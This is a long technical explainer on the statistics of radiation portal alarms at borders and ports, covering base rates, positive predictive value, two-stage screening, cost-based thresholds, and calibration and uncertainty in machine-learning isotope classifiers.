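The calculation is quicker in odds, which compare the number of real hazards with the number of harmless items. Before screening, the odds that a cargo item contains explosives are 100 to 10,000, or 1 to 100. An alarm multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often a hazard sets off the alarm than a harmless item does:

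$$\frac{PPV}{1-PPV} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{P_d}{P_{fa}}$$

Here the ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18. The odds become 18 to 100, and 18 out of 118 is again 0.15. This form is useful because it separates the detector's contribution (the ratio) from the traffic's (the starting odds).

Even a much better detector can give mostly false alarms in a place where hazards are much rarer. A detector with a Pd of 0.9 and a Pfa of 0.001 has a likelihood ratio of 900. If one vehicle in a million carries a hazard, then ten out of ten million do, and nine of those set off the alarm. The other 9,999,990 vehicles produce about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real, even though an alarm makes a hazard roughly 900 times as likely as before.

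A higher Pd would hardly change this. Even if the detector caught all ten hazards, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, Pfa would have to fall to about 0.9 in a million. Cazares argues that when hazards are extremely rare, only a Pfa of almost zero gives a high PPV, so a low PPV is not in itself a reason to reject a detector.

### What a second stage adds

The usual way to check an alarm is to send whatever set it off to a second detector. *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings*, a paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, explains that primary screening must have a high probability of detection without producing so many alarms that they overwhelm secondary inspection.

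In the air-cargo example, a more expensive second screener examines the 590 items that set off the first. It raises an alarm on 88 of the 90 that contain explosives and clears 475 of the 500 harmless ones. That leaves 113 alarms, of which 88 are real, so the PPV rises from 0.15 to 0.78. The overall Pd falls from 0.90 to 0.88 because the second screener clears two items that contain explosives.

The counts give the second screener a Pfa of 5 per cent (25 of 500), the same as the first, although Cazares describes it as lower. Its Pd is better, at 98 per cent, but this raises the likelihood ratio only from 18 to 19.6. Used alone on the original 10,100 items, it would have a PPV of about 16 per cent. Nearly all the improvement comes from using it second, because 15 per cent of the items that reach it contain explosives, compared with 1 per cent of the original items. Applying the same second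 stage to the alarms in the one-in-a-million example would raise the PPV from one in 1,100 to about one in 58.

Multiplying the two likelihood ratios is valid only if the second one describes performance on items that have already set off the first stage. Performance on those items may be much worse than on a fresh batch. Suppose that 400 of the 500 false alarms come from a kind of cargo that always sets off the second screener too, and that the second screener clears 95 of the other 100. That would leave 405 false alarms and 88 real ones, a PPV of 18 per cent. The operator would have paid for a second stage and lost two real detections to raise the PPV by three percentage points. Sending a truckload of tiles through a second portal of the same type has this problem.

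Shared misses are harder to notice. The second stage can't recover the ten items that the first one missed, because they go straight onto the plane. A manager might try to measure how often the first stage misses hazards in ordinary cargo by having the second stage check everything that the first one clears. The second stage will find nearly all of the missed hazards if the two stages miss different items, but it will find none if they miss the same ones, and the manager may then wrongly conclude that the first stage misses nothing. Planted test items avoid this mistake, because the manager knows how many there are.

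Both problems shrink when the second stage uses a different kind of information. For example, a handheld identifier can show what caused an alarm that a portal raised on the total count. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which has supplied portals to ports around the world, combines them with cameras, software that reads printed characters, and X-ray or gamma-ray scanners (Kuhn, Peña and colleagues, 2023, *Operationally Focused Data Analytics for Optimizing Radiation Portal Monitor–Based Nuclear Smuggling Detection*). An image of stacked tiles that matches the cargo papers is better evidence of a nuisance alarm than another count.

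### When nobody knows the base rate

The figure of one hazard in a million vehicles is only an illustration. Cazares suggests estimating the base rate roughly from historical data or intelligence tips. Such an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so it is better to calculate the PPV for several base rates. The table does this for a Pd of 0.9 and two values of Pfa, 0.001 (used above) and 0.02 (the alarm rate at the invented seaport in the model statement).

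| Base rate | Share of alarms that are real if Pfa is 0.001 | If Pfa is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 220 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 220,000 |

A supplier could then write, "If between one vehicle in 100,000 and one in 10 million carries a hazard, between one alarm in 110 and one in 11,000 is real." This range is very wide, but a single figure would hide the most important assumption, which is the share of vehicles carrying a hazard. The uncertainty in Pd matters far less. The test of 60 passes left Pd between 87 and 100 per cent, which changes the PPV by about 15 per cent at most. A more serious mistake, shown in the second column, is to take Pfa from a source-free test, which leaves out nuisance alarms and could overstate the PPV twentyfold.

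The PPV equals $P_d\,p$ divided by the share of vehicles that set off an alarm, which alarm logs record directly. In the totals that Owen gave Congress, that share was about one in 300. If one vehicle in a million had carried a hazard and $P_d$ had been 0.9, about one alarm in 3,600 would have been real.

Past inspections also put an upper limit on the PPV. If officers resolve $n$ typical alarms and find no hazard, then with 95 per cent confidence the PPV is at most about $3/n$. The 120 alarms at the invented seaport give a limit of 2.5 per cent, and 3,000 would give 0.1 per cent. This assumes that the officers were right every time.

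The base rate also differs between vehicles. Suppose a tip has already raised the chance that a particular truck carries a hazard to one in 1,000. If the detector with a likelihood ratio of 900 then raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 47 per cent. It would be a serious mistake for an officer to treat this alarm like any other because nearly all alarms are false.

### Why it can be worth checking every alarm

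The DHS Office of Inspector General notes that CBP's rules require officers to resolve every confirmed alarm. Checking can be worthwhile even when only one alarm in 1,100 is real. It is worthwhile if the PPV multiplied by the harm from a miss is greater than the burden of the check. A later section covers how operators react to such low odds.

*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017), which concerns cars and not radiation, sets out a similar comparison. An alarm has an expected cost of $R_{FP}(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of a collision and $R_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm. Silence has an expected cost of $R_{FN}P$, where $R_{FN}$ is the cost of an unannounced collision. The alarm is the cheaper choice whenever

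$$P > \frac{R_{FP}}{R_{FP}+R_{FN}}$$

In the paper's example, a missed collision is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the car should warn its driver whenever the probability of a collision is above 1 in 11.

The cost of checking an alarm at a port can be estimated from the 2016 press release on the revised portal settings. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory valued the officer time saved at over $10 million a year for over 230,000 fewer alarms, or about $43 per alarm. If one alarm in 1,100 is real, officers spend about $48,000 worth of time on checks for each real alarm. Checking every alarm is therefore worthwhile if missing a hazard would cost more than that on average. Even if delays to drivers and cargo made each check ten times as expensive, the break-even point would be under half a million dollars. Most smuggled or lost sources would do far less harm than a nuclear weapon, but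 GAO warns that an improvised nuclear device could cause hundreds of thousands of deaths.

This calculation takes the portals and their settings as given. Deciding whether to buy them is harder, because the benefit depends on how much they reduce the chance of successful smuggling. The National Academies' review of the ASP programme, *Evaluating Testing, Costs, & Benefits of ASPs*, warned that many of the costs, and particularly the benefits, are not easy to quantify. It recommended justifying the spending with "a convincing narrative" that covers all the costs and benefits.

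The consequences of each kind of error can also guide the choice of threshold. Engineers commonly fix one error rate and minimise the other. In *A Decision Theoretic Approach to Evaluate Radiation Detection Algorithms*, Nobles, Sego and colleagues (2013) propose minimising the expected loss instead, which accounts for both kinds of error. They calculate it from an algorithm's performance on a sample of data, the probability distribution of threat sources and the consequences of each error. They tune each algorithm to minimise its expected loss before comparing algorithms, so that a poor choice of threshold doesn't make a good algorithm look bad. Users can also enter their own assumptions about how often vehicles carry illicit material.

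In a simplified version with one type of source, the expected loss per vehicle is

$$L = p\,(1-P_d)\,C_{miss} + (1-p)\,P_{fa}\,C_{check}$$

The table applies this to the four thresholds of the hypothetical detector from the first section, treating each vehicle as one reading and leaving out nuisance alarms. One vehicle in a million carries the source. Losses are given per million vehicles, with the loss from one check as the unit.

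| Threshold (counts) | If a miss costs as much as 1,000 checks | 100,000 checks | 10 million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 23,000 | 23,400 | 63,000 |
| 460 | 1,390 | 5,350 | 401,000 |
| 480 | 220 | 19,000 | 1,900,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |

The best of the four thresholds is 480 in the first column of losses, 460 in the second and 440 in the third. A buyer who believes a miss would be catastrophic should accept far more false alarms, and therefore a lower PPV. For rare hazards, the base rate and the loss from a miss affect the choice only through their product. People who disagree about both may therefore still agree on the threshold, because it is the same for a hazard that is ten times rarer but ten times worse.

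### The revised portal settings

Changing the settings of real portals cut alarms by an average of 78 per cent at seaports and 44 per cent at land crossings, as the first section reported. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory calls the change Revised Operational Settings. By January 2016 it had reached 26 seaports, 16 land crossings and all of CBP's mobile portals. The laboratory's analysts study each portal and its usual cargo, calculate the likely benefits of several possible settings, and let CBP choose. The time saved by having fewer alarms freed the equivalent of more than 88 officers for other duties, and 70 per cent of the sites reported better safety because of lighter congestion.

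If the new settings removed only false alarms, the PPV rose by a factor of about 4.5 at seaports (1/0.22) and 1.8 at land crossings (1/0.56). That is an improvement for officers, but even with the seaport increase, an alarm that was real one time in 3,600 would still be real only one time in 800. GAO added later in 2016 that the upgraded portals at some busy ports still raised too many nuisance alarms for officers to do other work between alarms.

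The fall in alarms can't show whether the portals now miss more hazards or fewer. If the new settings had halved Pd at a seaport, the PPV would still have more than doubled, because false alarms fell by much more than half. Real alarms are also so rare that the yearly totals would barely change if all of them disappeared. As the first section noted, the laboratory claimed better detection without giving detection probabilities, but there is a good technical reason to think that detection could have improved. According to *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings*, algorithms that use gamma-ray energy detect small sources of nuclear material significantly better than algorithms that use the total count where naturally radioactive cargo limits how low the threshold can go. However, that paper comes from the same laboratory, and confirming the claim would require tests with known or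 simulated sources under both settings.

### Stating the result in whole numbers

The table of cargo items and the formula for the PPV contain the same information, but most people find the table much easier. Psychologists call the counts in the table *natural frequencies*. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* defines them as whole-number counts that preserve the structure of the sample, so that a reader can see which group is part of which. An example is "90 of the 100 dangerous items and 500 of the 10,000 harmless ones set off the alarm". The percentages alone, 90 per cent and 5 per cent, lose this structure, so a reader can't add them to get the total number of alarms.

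The best-known test problem is medical. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* reproduces a version in which 100 of 10,000 women screened have breast cancer. Of these 100, 80 have a positive mammogram, as do 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer. The chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer is therefore 80 out of 1,030, or about 8 per cent. *How general is the natural frequency effect* notes that experts such as physicians, like lay people, struggle to work this out when the same facts are given as probabilities.

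Gigerenzer and Hoffrage published the first major experiments in 1995. In these, 48 per cent of answers were correct with natural frequencies and 22 per cent with probabilities, according to the literature review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*. A later meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs is a better guide because it pooled many studies. It found that 24 per cent of answers were correct with natural frequencies and 4 per cent with probabilities, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). Natural frequencies therefore help a great deal, but about three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong when using them.

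Weber and colleagues found that many of those people had turned the counts back into probabilities and then got lost in the harder calculation. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, found that the format also helps with more complicated problems, such as those with more than one test. An officer who has both a portal alarm and a handheld reading faces such a problem. The research comes mainly from fields such as medicine, law and education, so applying it to radiation screening is an inference, though the arithmetic is identical.

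These experiments asked people to work out the answer themselves, but an officer at a lane should never have to do that. The agency can do the calculation beforehand and give the result in counts, in a briefing or on a display that grades alarms by probability. For the one-in-a-million example, it could write: "Out of every 10 million vehicles, about 10,000 will set off the alarm. If ten vehicles carry a hazard, nine will be among those 10,000, and one will pass without an alarm."

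## Getting a trustworthy probability from a machine-learning detector

The PPV is an average over all of a detector's alarms, so it is the same for a truck that barely crossed the threshold and one that far exceeded it. Machine-learning software can tell them apart because it gives each vehicle its own score. But an officer who sees a score of 0.99 will naturally read it as a 99 per cent chance of a hazard, when the true chance may be closer to 1 per cent. To turn the score into a usable probability, developers need labelled data not used in training, an estimate of the base rate, and a way to handle materials missing from the training data.

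### What the score is

A neural network that identifies radionuclides takes the counts in each energy bin and computes a raw number $z_k$ for each possible answer $k$. These numbers can be of any size, positive or negative. A formula called *softmax* converts them into scores between 0 and 1:

$$s_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments* (Bachleda, Minar and colleagues, 2026) uses softmax to score 25 possible answers: 24 types of source and plain background. Softmax makes any 25 numbers add up to 1, so the scores look like probabilities whether or not they are accurate.

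Training pushes a detector's scores towards real frequencies. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct answer, and with unlimited data its average is lowest when the scores match the frequencies in the training set. In practice, a large network can keep lowering the penalty on its training examples by moving scores closer to 0 and 1 long after this has stopped helping on new examples, which usually makes its scores overconfident.

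Developers also change the penalty to help a network learn about rare sources. In a typical set-up used by Bachleda and colleagues, about 98.5 per cent of the samples were background, so they chose focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. However, the scores that minimise focal loss no longer equal the true frequencies.

Some scores are even harder to justify as probabilities. Sayre, Bjorndahl and colleagues (2026), in *Low cost, mobile radiation anomaly detection with deep adversarial auto encoders*, trained an anomaly detector on background radiation alone. One network, the encoder, compresses each five-second spectrum into 32 numbers. Another, the discriminator, learns to tell these codes from random draws from a normal distribution, while the encoder learns to make its codes resemble those draws. A spectrum from a radioactive source should then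 produce an unusual code. The paper treats the discriminator's output "directly as a probability" that the spectrum is anomalous.

On simulated data from a city street, a cut-off of 0.5 produced 197 false alarms an hour. Each hour contains 720 five-second spectra, so more than a quarter of the ordinary background spectra scored above 0.5. Sayre and colleagues had to raise the cut-off to 0.841 to reduce the rate to 0.48 an hour. This is expected because the discriminator had only compared background with random numbers, and if this kind of training succeeds completely, it gives ordinary background a score of about 0.5. A score of 0.841 therefore does not mean an 84 per cent chance of a source, although the output can still be a useful alarm signal.

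### Calibration on held-out data

To check the scores, a developer sets aside labelled items before training and runs the finished model on them. The developer then groups the items by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its items that are real hazards. Plotting that share against the average score gives a *reliability diagram*, on which a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The table shows the figures for an invented detector and 2,000 held-out items, half of them hazards.

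| Average score | Items | Real hazards | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 800 | 64 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 150 | 54 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 96 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 0.98 | 800 | 736 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

This detector is overconfident at both ends of its score range. Of the items that scored about 0.98, 8 per cent were harmless, four times the 2 per cent implied by the score.

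The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each group. With $n_b$ items in group $b$, an average score of $s_b$, an observed share of $o_b$ and $N$ items in all,

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|o_b - s_b|$$

Here it is about 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. For a model with many possible answers, the usual version compares the score of the top answer with the share of top answers that are correct. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen, 2026) includes this version among its diagnostics for isotope classifiers.

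The simplest repair is *temperature scaling*, which divides every raw number by the same constant $T$ before applying softmax:

$$s_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the scores less extreme. The developer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest average logarithmic penalty on the held-out items. For the data in the table, assuming every item has its group's average score, the best $T$ is about 1.6. It changes a score of 0.98 to 0.92 and a score of 0.75 to 0.67, and it lowers the ECE to about 0.4 percentage points. Because these items were used to choose $T$, the developer should confirm the improvement on different items.

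Temperature scaling never changes which answer ranks highest, and for a detector with only two possible answers it leaves the ROC curve unchanged. It fits only one number, so it doesn't need much data. But it can't correct a model that is overconfident about some radionuclides and underconfident about others.

Buyers need Pd and Pfa as well as a low ECE. If one truck in 10,000 carries a hazard, a model that gives every truck a score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated but useless. Chance also affects the plot. The 96 hazards among 150 items in the fourth row are consistent with a true share of about 56 to 72 per cent.

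An average can also hide errors that cancel out. In *Comparative study of machine learning and statistical methods for automatic identification*, Phan, Bobin and colleagues (2025) note that radionuclide studies typically count any output above 0.5 as a detection. They instead chose cut-offs on held-out data so that about 1 per cent of spectra would produce a false identification. Their neural networks had rates of 0.94 and 0.99 per cent over the whole test set, but the rate moved away from 1 per cent within groups of spectra with different total counts or different numbers of radionuclides. A detector at a port where most signals are weak could therefore have a different error rate from the advertised one, even if it passed the overall check.

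### Correcting for the base rate

Like a PPV measured in a test, even a perfectly calibrated score is only right for the mix of items behind it, and developers often make half of the calibration items threats. If $q$ is the share of threats in that mix, $p$ the share in the field and $s$ the calibrated score, the probability $P$ in the field follows from

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

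This is Bayes' rule in odds form again. Suppose $s$ is 0.99, half the calibration items were threats, and one item in 10,000 is a threat in the field. The score gives odds of 99 to 1. The calibration odds were even, so dividing by them changes nothing. Multiplying by the field odds of 1 to 9,999 gives 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101. The chance that this item is a threat is therefore 1 in 102, or about 1 per cent.

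| Calibrated score (half threats) | Chance of a threat if the base rate is 1 in 10,000 | If it is 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 102 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 101 |

A screen that rounds to two decimal places would show both 0.999 and 0.9999 as 1.00, although at the higher base rate the first score means a 1 in 11 chance of a threat and the second a 1 in 2 chance. The highest scores are also the hardest to check. By the $3/n$ rule from the previous section, a developer would need about 30,000 items scoring about 0.9999, all of them threats, to confirm that no more than one in 10,000 such items is harmless.

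Calibration has to come before the correction for the base rate. In the invented detector's top group, at a base rate of one in 10,000, the raw score of 0.98 would give a chance of 1 in 205, whereas the observed share of 0.92 gives 1 in 870. An error of six percentage points on the balanced data therefore becomes an error of about a factor of four in the corrected probability.

The same correction applies when a detector identifies a radionuclide. The developer multiplies each radionuclide's score by its share in the field divided by its share in the calibration data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model calibrated on equal numbers of each radionuclide gives iodine-123 a score of 0.7 and technetium-99m a score of 0.3, but technetium passes the detector 20 times as often as iodine. The weighted scores are then 0.7 for iodine and 0.3 × 20 = 6 for technetium, so the probability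 that the source is technetium is 6/6.7, or about 90 per cent.

Alarm logs can supply base rates for common isotopes. In *Domain-Aware ML-Driven Predictive Analytics for Real-Time Proliferation Detection in Urban Environments*, Ayton, Soni and colleagues counted alerts from sensors in Washington, DC, and Fairfax, Virginia, over several months in each place. Technetium-99m was the most common isotope, with 10,283 alerts. The logs contained no isotopes linked to nuclear weapons programmes, so they could not provide a base rate for those.

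Lalor and colleagues call a change in the mix of isotopes between training and use *prior shift*. Reweighting the detector's scores corrects for this shift if each isotope still produces the same range of spectra. If the spectra also differ, because the background or the detector has changed, reweighting won't fix the scores.

### Noise in the counts and uncertainty in the model

The software can give two isotopes a probability of 0.5 each because the spectrum has too few counts to tell them apart, or because the model was trained on too few spectra of that kind. *Decoding Neutron Star Observations* (2023), an astrophysics paper, calls uncertainty in the data *aleatoric* and uncertainty in the model *epistemic*. An officer can reduce count noise by counting for longer, but this doesn't make up for missing training data.

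One way to separate them is to train an *ensemble*, several networks that start from different random values, and compare their outputs. Suppose five networks classify spectra as either technetium-99m or iodine-123. For one spectrum, all five give technetium a probability of 0.5. For another, they give it 0.95, 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the networks disagree only about the second spectrum.

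Entropy puts a number on this. For two possible answers, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and zero when the answer is certain. If $p_m$ is the score from network $m$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average over $M$ networks, the disagreement is

$$D = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

For the first spectrum, $D$ is 0, so the uncertainty appears to come from noise and a longer count is worth trying. For the second, $D$ is about 0.5 bits, half of the total uncertainty, and the officer would do better to call an expert. *Universal uncertainty estimation for nuclear detector signals with neural networks* (2021) similarly used the spread across an ensemble to flag detector pulses with abnormal shapes.

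*Bayesian neural networks* replace each fixed weight in the network with a probability distribution and average the predictions over it. Exact calculation is rarely feasible, so developers use approximations, which can be badly calibrated. *Bayesian approach for uncertainty quantification of hybrid spectral unmixing in γ-ray spectrometry* (Phan, Bobin and colleagues, 2026) tests two of these approximations on a related problem. Its method combines a statistical fit with a pre-trained neural network. The fit treats the spectrum as a mixture of known signatures (the typical spectrum of each radionuclide). The network describes how surrounding material changes their shape, using a single variable between 0 and 1.

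Researchers simulated 500 spectra for each of 500 mixtures of cobalt-60 and background, calculated intervals meant to contain the true value 95.4 per cent of the time, and counted how many did. One approximation puts a bell curve around the best estimate and takes less than a tenth of a second. The other draws 1,000 samples from the full distribution and takes several minutes.

In an example with several thousand counts, the intervals from both the fast and slow methods contained the true value 94 to 95 per cent of the time. In another, with 109 counts from cobalt and 372 from background, the fast intervals for the shape variable contained it only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the slow ones. This is a problem for screening, because short measurements produce low counts and an officer at a lane can't wait several minutes for a calculation. Phan and colleagues suggest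 quickly checking whether the estimate stays within its possible range after adding or subtracting three standard deviations. If it does, the fast method is generally safe, unless background dominates the counts.

Even the slow intervals account only for count noise, not errors in the pre-trained network. At around 100,000 counts, the coverage of both methods could drift from 95.4 per cent, because the noise was so small that the network's slight errors in the shape of the signatures began to matter.

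### Unfamiliar inputs and the answer "unknown"

Like template matching, a softmax classifier may strongly favour a wrong answer when the true material is missing from its list. *Improve Uncertainty Estimation for Unknown Classes in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Buu Phan, 2018) studied this problem with images and found that Bayesian techniques alone did not capture the uncertainty well. An ensemble has the same weakness, since networks trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer.

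A safer design adds a separate check of whether the input resembles the training data. The software can fit a mixture of known signatures to the measured spectrum and reject all of them if the remaining difference is too large to be count noise. It can also use an autoencoder, which compresses the spectrum and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the spectrum is unfamiliar.

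However, harmless changes also look unfamiliar. Sayre and colleagues compared detectors on background from the Dallas area, then added background from a ranch in south-west Texas. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random spectrum with a source scores higher than a random background spectrum. Adding the ranch data lowered this area from 0.914 to 0.899 for their autoencoder and from 0.831 to 0.701 for isolation forest, a standard method.

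When the check fails, or when no answer scores highly enough, the software can report "unknown" and leave the decision to a person. Suppose a model names an isotope for each of 1,000 alarms and gets 900 right. If it reports "unknown" for the 200 least certain, it might get 776 of the other 800 right, or 97 per cent. The performance statement should include both the 97 per cent and the number of unknowns, because the accuracy figure alone would hide the 200 cases that now go to specialists. An "unknown" should also lead to further checks on the vehicle, because it is not evidence that the cargo is harmless.

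### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct answer. It works with any model that produces scores, even if those scores are badly calibrated.

Suppose a developer wants sets that contain the true radionuclide at least 90 per cent of the time, and has 99 labelled spectra that the model did not train on. For each spectrum, the developer calculates an error, which is 1 minus the score of the correct answer, and then sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. The 90th error becomes the limit, $e^*$. With $n$ spectra and an accepted failure rate of $\alpha$, the position in the list is

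$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new spectrum, the set contains every radionuclide whose score is at least $1 - e^*$.

If $e^*$ is 0.85, an isotope needs a score of at least 0.15 to be included in the set. A spectrum that scores 0.62 for technetium-99m, 0.31 for iodine-123 and 0.07 for everything else combined gives a set of two medical isotopes. If a spectrum scores 0.97 for caesium-137, the set contains only caesium-137. If no isotope reaches 0.15, the set is empty and the software can report "unknown".

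The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. If the new spectrum comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted by size, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90 (slightly more if there are ties). The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the prediction sets will then be large.

However, the 90 per cent is an average over all spectra, so it guarantees very little for rare hazards. If one item in 10,000 is a threat, the sets could leave out the right answer for every threat and still be correct 99.99 per cent of the time. Calculating a separate limit for each class, using only spectra from that class, makes the guarantee hold for threats as well, whatever the base rate. A 99 per cent guarantee then requires at least 99 spectra per class, because with fewer the formula would give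 a position beyond the end of the list.

The argument about ranks also fails if field data differ from the calibration data. Suppose a new background or an ageing detector makes the errors larger, so that 30 per cent of them exceed $e^*$ instead of 10 per cent. The sets will then contain the truth only 70 per cent of the time, although the screen still shows 90 per cent. Materials missing from the list are a worse problem, because no set can include them. If they cause one alarm in 20, and the sets contain the truth for 90 per cent of the other alarms, the overall rate is about 86 per cent.

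The method can also control false alarms from an anomaly detector, using only background data. The software compares each new spectrum's score with the scores of $n$ held-out background spectra. If $r$ of these are at least as high, the new spectrum's p-value is $(r+1)/(n+1)$. At 720 spectra an hour, raising an alarm only when the p-value is 1/1,440 or lower would allow at most one false alarm every two hours on average. This requires at least 1,439 background spectra, which take about two hours to measure. These spectra must be representative of operating conditions. If they were collected on a dry afternoon, the false alarm limit may not hold when rain raises the background.

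### Learned and statistical methods on gamma spectra

A neural network is not always the best source of a probability. In 2025, Phan and colleagues compared neural networks, which learned to identify radionuclides directly from the spectrum, with *spectral unmixing*, a statistical method that finds the mixture of known signatures most likely to have produced the measured counts. They simulated 200,000 spectra for each of three scenarios and kept a fifth for testing. Each spectrum contained background and up to four radionuclides from a list of eight or nine.

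The table gives results for their network that tested for all the radionuclides at once. A false positive here is a spectrum for which the method reported at least one absent radionuclide, and a miss is one for which it left out at least one that was present.

| Condition | Method | All radionuclides correct | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures known exactly | Neural network | 95.5% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
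| | Unmixing | 97.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Signatures vary, methods ignore it | Neural network | 85.0% | 4.5% | 11.0% |
| | Unmixing | 82.8% | 12.2% | 5.9% |
| Signatures vary, methods allow for it | Neural network | 90.7% | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| | Unmixing | 93.6% | 0.9% | 5.7% |

Unmixing was better whenever it had the right signatures or a good model of how they vary. It also kept its false positives at or below the intended 1 per cent across different counts, because its statistical test accounts for Poisson noise. With the wrong signatures, it fitted the difference with radionuclides that weren't there, and its false positives rose to 12 per cent. The middle rows cover a narrower range of variation than the last two, so they are not directly comparable. The study also assumed a known background, which helps unmixing but which a moving detector would not have.

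Bachleda and colleagues tested the harder problem of a detector moving through a simulated city, using 300 one-hour runs for training and 300 for testing. At less than one false alarm an hour, their best neural network detected 43.3 per cent of sources and correctly identified 29.5 per cent. The previous best method, a statistical one that also breaks a spectrum into components, detected 41.5 per cent and correctly identified 26.3 per cent. The statistical method performed better at stricter limits on false alarms. The detection rates are low because the benchmark's designers chose source strengths that simpler algorithms would detect only about half the time. The rates are therefore useful for comparing algorithms, but not as estimates of Pd at a port.

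Emmons, Truax and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP*, used real data, about 1,600 laboratory spectra from high-resolution germanium detectors, covering 65 isotopes. Experts had already fitted the peaks in each spectrum. The best model, an ensemble of decision trees, was much better overall than standard commercial software, and the gap remained on 123 newer spectra that the team had held out. On those, 92 per cent of the isotopes the model identified were really present, compared with 68 per cent for the software. But the model found only 92 per cent of the isotopes present, while the software found 97 per cent. A laboratory may accept more missed isotopes in return for fewer false identifications, but this may not suit a border agency that worries most about misses.

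The team also used SHAP, a method that divides the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the input features. The strongest peak of the isotope in question usually contributed most, as it should. A zirconium-97 peak also raised the score for niobium-97, which decays quickly and mostly appears alongside zirconium-97, its parent.

The same reliance on accompanying isotopes led to a false positive for yttrium-93, which made up only about 3 per cent of the data. The model reported it in a spectrum where the analysts had not detected it, because other short-lived isotopes that usually occur with it were present. SHAP showed the cause to someone who already knew the answer was wrong, but it can't flag such an error by itself because, as Emmons and colleagues point out, it doesn't use the true label.

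### From simulation to the field

Most models for gamma spectra learn from simulations because labelled measurements are scarce. To measure how much accuracy is lost this way, Lalor and colleagues trained several types of neural network on 1.4 million simulated spectra of 32 isotopes and tested them on real spectra from two types of handheld detector. The networks were right 74 to 82 per cent of the time. Networks of the same types trained on labelled real spectra made no errors, which shows that the test was easy. This was because the signals were strong and each spectrum had only one isotope.

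The spread within an ensemble was a poor indicator of this shortfall. The team trained ten versions of each network, and their accuracy typically varied by only one to three percentage points, even though all of them fell short by about 20 points or more. The versions may have disagreed about individual spectra, but anyone who used the small spread in accuracy as the measure of uncertainty would have greatly underestimated the error.

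Calibrating on simulated data does not help either. Suppose a classifier is right 98 per cent of the time in simulation, and temperature scaling brings its average score to 0.98. If it is right only 75 per cent of the time in the field and its average score stays the same, it will be overconfident by 23 percentage points.

*Domain adaptation* recovers part of the loss. It adds unlabelled field spectra to the training and penalises the network for representing them differently from simulated ones. With the best technique for each network, accuracy on the real spectra rose to between 89 and 94 per cent, although some techniques gave no improvement. Networks also performed worse on spectra from a simulation program they had not trained on. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely the predicted mixture matched the true one, they scored 0.62 to 0.67, against 0.88 to 0.90 when trained on that program's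 own output. Adaptation raised the best score only to 0.70.

An agency therefore needs some calibration data from its own lanes, but even real data have uncertain labels. Ayton and colleagues had software group the unusual spectra from their city sensors, and experts then named the isotope behind each group. They acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, because nobody knows what passed the sensors. Port alarms can be labeled more reliably, since officers investigate each one and can record what they find.

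As with Pd, the scores of real hazards still have to come from test sources or injection studies. When the displayed probability is small, a relative error in how often hazards reach a given score produces nearly the same relative error in that probability. If simulated hazards reach the score twice as often as real ones would, the officer sees about 2 per cent when the true probability is 1 per cent.

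## How operators come to trust alarms too much or too little

A well-calibrated probability helps only if the operator acts on it sensibly. Human-factors researchers call relying too heavily on automation *misuse* and using it too little *disuse*. The terms come from Parasuraman and Riley, who warned in 1997 that misuse can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces both misuse and disuse to poor choices between using the automation and doing the task manually, for example when an operator misjudges how useful each option is.

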